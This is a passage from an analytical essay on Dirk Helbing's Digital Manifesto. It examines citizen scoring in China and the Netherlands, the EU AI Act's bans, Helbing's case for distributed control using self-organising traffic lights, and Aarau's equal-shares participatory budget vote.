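The last row is the best factual defence of the manifesto. *Central Planning, Local Experiments* (Ohlberg, Ahmed and Lang, 2017) still described the aim as a central store of data that the state could use to monitor people and firms and change their behaviour.

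A defender can also reply that the box was about what scoring makes possible, with China as an illustration. The argument then holds, since losing a mortgage over a petition would be wrong whether or not it happens in China, but this does not excuse presenting the illustration as fact. Daum, in *Untrustworthy*, objects to using China as a blank slate for hypothetical fears because doing so "causes more confusion than clarity" and can distract from more pressing problems. China's police systems are one such problem. The platform used in Xinjiang is far more invasive than social credit, and a reader who looks only for a score will miss it.

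### Scores in democracies

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score between 0 and 1. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials examined the applications with high scores. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and some had to repay a whole year's benefit or more over a missing signature. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

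The manifesto warned that a score would punish every small mistake, and the Dutch case fits that warning better than anything in Rongcheng does. The Dutch score covered only one benefit, so it was not a citizen score in the full sense. But the Dutch parents did not know they had a score, while residents of Rongcheng could ask for theirs at city hall.

A Dutch court had already stopped a related system, SyRI, in February 2020. SyRI combined data from many government agencies to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court found that it violated the right to private life because outsiders could not check how it worked.

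Helbing and colleagues cite an Austrian "triage system for the unemployed", which they say had been convicted of breaking the law. The employment service wanted to sort jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work and spend less on training for those with the lowest chances. Being a woman or over 50 lowered a person's predicted chance. Austria's data protection authority banned the system in 2020, but a court lifted the ban that December, so "convicted" was wrong when they wrote it in 2022.

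### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of scoring since 2 February 2025. Article 5 forbids AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to certain kinds of bad treatment. The ban applies when the treatment is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, such as a bank refusing a loan because of someone's political posts. The European Commission's first draft covered only public authorities, but the final text also covers companies.

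A bank can therefore still score borrowers on how they repaid earlier loans. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, published two days after the ban took effect, a welfare agency may estimate the risk of fraud from relevant data, but not from such things as a claimant's behaviour on social media or the nationality of their spouse. By that standard, the Dutch childcare model would probably be illegal today.

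The Act might not apply to Meritown's scheme, because it covers only AI and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people, which fairly describes the scheme's 389 fixed point values. Data protection law fills part of this gap, because it limits decisions based solely on automated processing whether or not AI is involved. Enforcement also has a gap. Under the Act, companies can face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far to fine its own authorities, which run the welfare systems.

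Article 5 also bans manipulative AI, but the ban is narrower than a reader of the manifesto might expect. It applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and noticeably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability or poverty makes them easy to exploit.

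A biased search ranking like the one in the Indian experiment probably would not meet all these conditions, since a regulator would have to show that a changed vote is a significant harm. The Act deals with elections mainly by classing AI intended to influence voting as "high-risk", which means its makers must document, test and supervise it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the bans on social scoring and manipulation unchanged.

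## Why Helbing expects central control to fail, and what he proposes instead

Helbing thinks scoring and manipulation work well enough to do harm, so laws against them make sense, but he also argues that nobody could run a modern society with them. *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems* (Helbing, 2015) argues that as the world becomes more networked, its complexity grows faster than the amount of data and much faster than processing power, so a central controller would lose control over time. He prefers distributed control, in which many local units respond to their own surroundings.

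### Can computers keep up?

Helbing assumed that processing power doubles every 18 months and the amount of data every 12. At those rates, processing power grows about 100-fold in ten years and data about 1,000-fold. A controller that could process all the data at the start could process only a tenth of it after ten years, and a hundredth after twenty.

The result depends on whether data or computing power doubles faster, and with recent hardware, computing power now does. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled at that pace since 2024. If that pace continued for ten years, computing power would grow about 10,000-fold, and the share of data a controller could process would rise tenfold. Neither rate is likely to last that long, and Epoch AI's figure covers only AI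 chips, but the calculation no longer supports Helbing's conclusion.

His claim about how fast complexity grows is harder to test, because he distinguishes structural, dynamic, functional and algorithmic complexity without measuring any of them. Every new product can interact with all the existing ones, so twenty products can form about a million groups, and each further product doubles that number. No computer could keep up with such growth, but most of these groups make no difference to anyone.

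The calculation also overstates how much data good control needs, because it assumes a controller must have all the data. A controller needs only the few data that matter for its purpose, in time to act on them. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm by measuring one temperature.

Helbing's better argument is that a distant centre often overlooks local knowledge. A shopkeeper may know why customers stayed away on Tuesday, but that knowledge may never reach a ministry's database. The economist Friedrich Hayek made much the same case against central planning in 1945. Faster chips do not solve this problem, although phones and sensors now record a good deal that planners in Hayek's time could not have known.

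Faster chips also do little to help predict chaotic systems, which magnify tiny differences. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measuring everything ten times as precisely extends the useful forecast by only a little over three days. Local controllers face the same limit, but they can often manage with short forecasts.

The Digital Manifesto went further, claiming that even a superintelligent machine could not match the collective intelligence of a whole population, meaning the ability of many people who judge independently to find better answers together than most would alone. As a general claim, this looks doubtful now that an AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although in mathematics everyone agrees on what counts as success. A machine may find the cheapest route for a railway, but no one can decide from data alone how much noise the people living along it should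 have to accept.

### Side effects and goals

Two of Helbing's other premises do not depend on computing power. One is that interventions have side effects. Health insurers handed out fitness bracelets to reduce heart disease, and Scientific American's version of the manifesto warns that the extra exercise might lead to more hip operations. It concludes that an improvement in one area "almost inevitably" makes another worse. That goes too far, since clean drinking water made people healthier without any comparable harm. But a controller who measures only heart disease will not notice a rise in hip operations.

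The other premise is that nobody knows which goal to optimise. Suppose a policy adds a year to life expectancy and costs everyone 2% of their income. People disagree about whether that is an improvement because they value longer life and income differently. Helbing and his co-authors conclude that a society should let people pursue different goals, which also prepares it better for surprises. This is his strongest premise, because better computers do not weaken it. Still, even a decentralised town with one budget has to choose between a playground and a bus shelter.

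### Strong enough for an election, too weak to govern?

The manifesto warns that whoever controls big nudging can win elections, yet it also calls attempts to control opinions "doomed to fail". These claims conflict if taken literally, but a narrower version of each can be true.

Experiments have found that most nudges have small and uneven effects. Even these could tip a close election, because an election has a fixed date and a clear count. Running a society is harder because the controller has to meet many goals at once, for years, while people adapt to whatever the controller does.

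This makes the prediction of failure less comforting. A government could win re-election through manipulation and then govern badly, and many dictatorships have lasted for decades with badly run economies.

### Crowds that copy each other

In the manifesto, Helbing and his co-authors also fear for collective intelligence, which they think requires people to search for information and decide independently. An experiment Helbing co-authored partly supports this view. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and had them estimate each answer five times. Between rounds, participants saw either the average of the others' answers, all the individual answers, or nothing.

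When people saw the others' answers, their estimates moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate. They also became more confident. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 60, 80 and 130. Their average is 90, and their range includes the right answer. After seeing each other's guesses, they say 86, 89 and 95. The average is still 90, but the right answer is now outside the range, and an observer would mistake their close agreement for knowledge.

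Other researchers doubt that social influence always does this. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the result surprising, because an earlier study had found that feedback as statistics or arguments made estimates more accurate. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the first guesses are distributed and how much a few people dominate the network.

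The experiment applies best to factual questions in politics, such as what a bridge will cost, and less well to whether to build it, which has no correct answer to measure errors against. It is also a poor model of filter bubbles, because participants converged after all receiving information about the same group, whereas personalised feeds are supposed to drive groups apart. A single popular ranking that everyone sees would be a closer match.

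The finding is also a problem for Helbing, because he wants citizens to deliberate online, which means they will influence each other. A platform could reduce the problem by showing people arguments before they vote and hiding the running totals until voting closes.

### Traffic lights without a timetable

Helbing's best evidence for distributed control comes from traffic lights. Cities usually time the lights in advance for typical situations, such as the morning rush hour, which never occur exactly as planned. *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (Lämmer and Helbing, 2008) describes a system in which each junction controls its own lights. Sensors detect approaching cars, and a computer at the junction calculates how many cars per second each road could send through, counting the time lost in switching. The road with the highest figure gets the green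 light.

Suppose 12 cars approach on one road and 3 on another, one car can pass every two seconds, and switching takes five seconds. Serving the 12 cars takes 29 seconds, which gives 0.41 cars per second. Serving the 3 cars takes 11 seconds, or 0.27 cars per second, so the busier road goes first.

In simulations of a single junction, this rule worked well in light traffic. Above about 60% of capacity it failed, because the side streets got green lights too rarely or too briefly. Lämmer and Helbing therefore added a second rule that gives priority to any road whose queue has grown too long and guarantees every road a turn within a maximum time, such as 180 seconds. The second rule alone did worse than a fixed timetable, but the two rules together produced shorter queues than the timetable at every level of traffic.

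It also outperformed a timetable in a simulated network of 81 junctions, but this was a weak test because the timetable had random offsets between junctions and so no planned green waves. Helbing and Lämmer later tested it against a stronger alternative, a modern adaptive controller with green waves, in a simulation of central Dresden. Travel times fell and became more predictable. Popular Science's *Giving Traffic Lights a Mind of Their Own Can Reduce Congestion* (2010) put the reduction in delays at 10 to 30%.

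The 2008 simulations let only one stream of traffic through a junction at a time, so Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel had to extend the algorithm for real streets, where, for example, a signal may control several lanes and some streams can safely share a green phase. In 2020 Lucerne completed the first Swiss pilot of *Selbst-Steuerung* (self-control). The city reported in *Mehr Grün für alle Verkehrsteilnehmende* (2020) that buses kept their priority while everyone else waited clearly less. Dresden has used a more central approach on its main north-south route, where a higher-level computer calculates the green times for buses and trams, according to TU Dresden (2017).

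Engineers gave all the traffic lights the same goal of minimising waiting time, whereas citizens have goals of their own. Even minimising waiting time involves political choices. Lämmer's system counts a bus or tram as a column of fifteen cars (TU Dresden, 2009), and a driver and a bus passenger might well disagree about that number. The study therefore supports local control where people have already agreed on a goal, while Helbing's political argument starts from the fact that they have not. The junctions also did well only under a common rule that protected the side streets, so the study does not support local freedom alone.

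### What Helbing wants to build

The manifesto's ten principles combine local freedom with common rules of this kind. Five address power over information by calling for decentralised information systems, transparency, less distorted information, filters that users control, and informational self-determination, which is a person's right to decide who uses data about them, for what purpose and for how long. Four are meant to help people with differences cooperate, through diversity, compatible systems, digital assistants and support for collective intelligence. The remaining principle is to teach people to use digital technology responsibly.

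Personal data stores would put informational self-determination into practice. The law would require companies to automatically send a copy of each person's data, in a standard format, to a store that person controls. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, lets people demand a copy of their data, but they have to ask each company separately.

With user-controlled filters, people could choose and adjust the algorithms that select their news and search results. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. The platforms still design that system, so users cannot freely choose their filters.

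Helbing also proposed a "Planetary Nervous System", a sensor network that would keep FuturICT's idea of real-time data but put citizens in charge. It would measure the side effects of what people do, such as noise and pollution, and make the data available to all. His group at ETH built a prototype called Nervousnet, an app that let people record data from their phone's sensors and decide what to share. It remained a research project. Such a network is of little use until many people join, so early users probably had little reason to stay.

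In his book *Next Civilization* (2021), Helbing combined digital democracy with "socio-ecological finance". Digital democracy was his name for online deliberation, voting and data systems under citizens' control. Under socio-ecological finance, people would earn several kinds of digital money for actions with good side effects, such as planting trees. He had outlined the reasoning in 2015. Suppose a factory gains 100 from an expansion and its neighbours lose 60. If the factory pays the neighbours 80, both sides end up 20 better off. Helbing wanted to record different kinds of benefit and harm separately because he thought ordinary money was too crude to guide a complex economy. Researchers built a prototype called Finance 4.0, but it did not become a working financial system.

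The scheme resembles the citizen scores Helbing opposes, because somebody would have to record good deeds and decide what they are worth, as the information gatherers in Rongcheng did. As a safeguard, he proposes using many scales instead of one. But if people could trade one kind of token for another, the exchange rates would bring back a single scale. Otherwise, few shops would accept the tokens.

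### The vote in Aarau

The most thorough test of any part of the programme took place in the Swiss city of Aarau in 2023, where residents decided how to spend 50,000 francs. They proposed 161 ideas, of which 33 reached the ballot, and each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. Non-citizens and teenagers could also vote. The city chose the voting method partly because of a laboratory experiment reported in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023).

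The standard method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Aarau used the "method of equal shares", which divides the budget equally among the voters, about 29 francs each, and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from what remains of their shares. A "wild bees' paradise" was the third most popular project, with support from 34% of voters, but it cost 20,000 francs, which was 40% of the budget, and its supporters held only 34%. The city used a variant that raises the shares step by step so that little of the budget goes unspent, but the project still wasn't funded.

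*Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which Helbing co-authored, compared the two methods using the same ballots. Equal shares funded 17 projects, while the standard method would have funded 7. Five districts got more projects and none got fewer. Voters' representation rose by 19%, but this measure counts how many of a voter's chosen projects won. A 20,000-franc project counts the same as a 500-franc one, which favours any method that funds many cheap projects.

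The researchers also asked people what they thought of the methods:

| Survey result | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer equal shares | 54% | 80% |
| Find equal shares fairer | 45% | 89% |
| Think it fair that some projects with more votes get no money | not asked | 41% |

The rise in approval is only limited evidence of growing support. Before the vote, people judged an invented example with five projects and five voters. Afterwards they judged the real results, and two of the three outcomes offered came from versions of equal shares. The researchers could match only about 250 people across the surveys and the vote. The 41% suggests that many people like the overall result of equal shares but not the rule that produces it.

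Turnout was low, with 1,703 voters, of whom 1,330 came from Aarau, about 6% of its residents. The budget was little more than 2 francs per resident. By the end of 2024, nine of the 17 projects were complete, five had received extensions, and three had proved impossible, mainly for practical or financial reasons.

Other places have since used the method. In Świecie, Poland, it funded 17 of 22 projects, compared with 9 under the standard method. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, also lists Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland, and concedes that most of the evidence is local. Aarau shows that a city can use a fairer voting rule and that many participants will accept it, but not that such a rule would work for a national budget, where one railway line can cost more than thousands of small projects and is useless if only half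 of it is built.

### Helbing's position in 2026

Helbing now sees AI as a possible aid to this kind of democracy as well as a threat. He co-wrote the introduction to *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 34-chapter handbook edited by Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues. The editors want language models to support human deliberation without replacing it, and several chapters discuss how AI could check facts, translate, or summarise what thousands of citizens have written. In their chapter, Helbing and Sachit Mahajan propose repairing safeguards such as checks and balances, reviving public debate, and adding new forms of participation such as Aarau's.

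In the handbook, Pournaras also describes simulations in which AI went beyond assisting voters, with more than 50,000 AI personas estimating how people who abstain would have voted. The AI's mistakes changed the outcome less under equal shares and similar voting methods than under the standard method. He still concludes that nothing can replace people's own participation.

The introduction repeats, almost unchanged, the argument that complexity grows faster than data and data faster than processing power. The editors add that real-world applications may run into Gödel's and Turing's theorems about questions that no general method can answer. This does little to strengthen the argument, because a ministry can manage a city without answering every possible question, and the theorems limit decentralised systems just as much.

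Helbing's other chapter warns of "cybernetic societies", which computers would manage using digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model that constantly takes in data from the thing it represents, such as an engine, a city or a person. A government could test a measure on the twin and then steer the real population towards its preferred result. Helbing fears that people could lose their privacy, dignity and freedom to decide for themselves in the name of safety and sustainability, and that societies may soon depend on such systems too heavily to abandon them. Unlike the calculation about data and processing power, these objections would still apply if the system worked.
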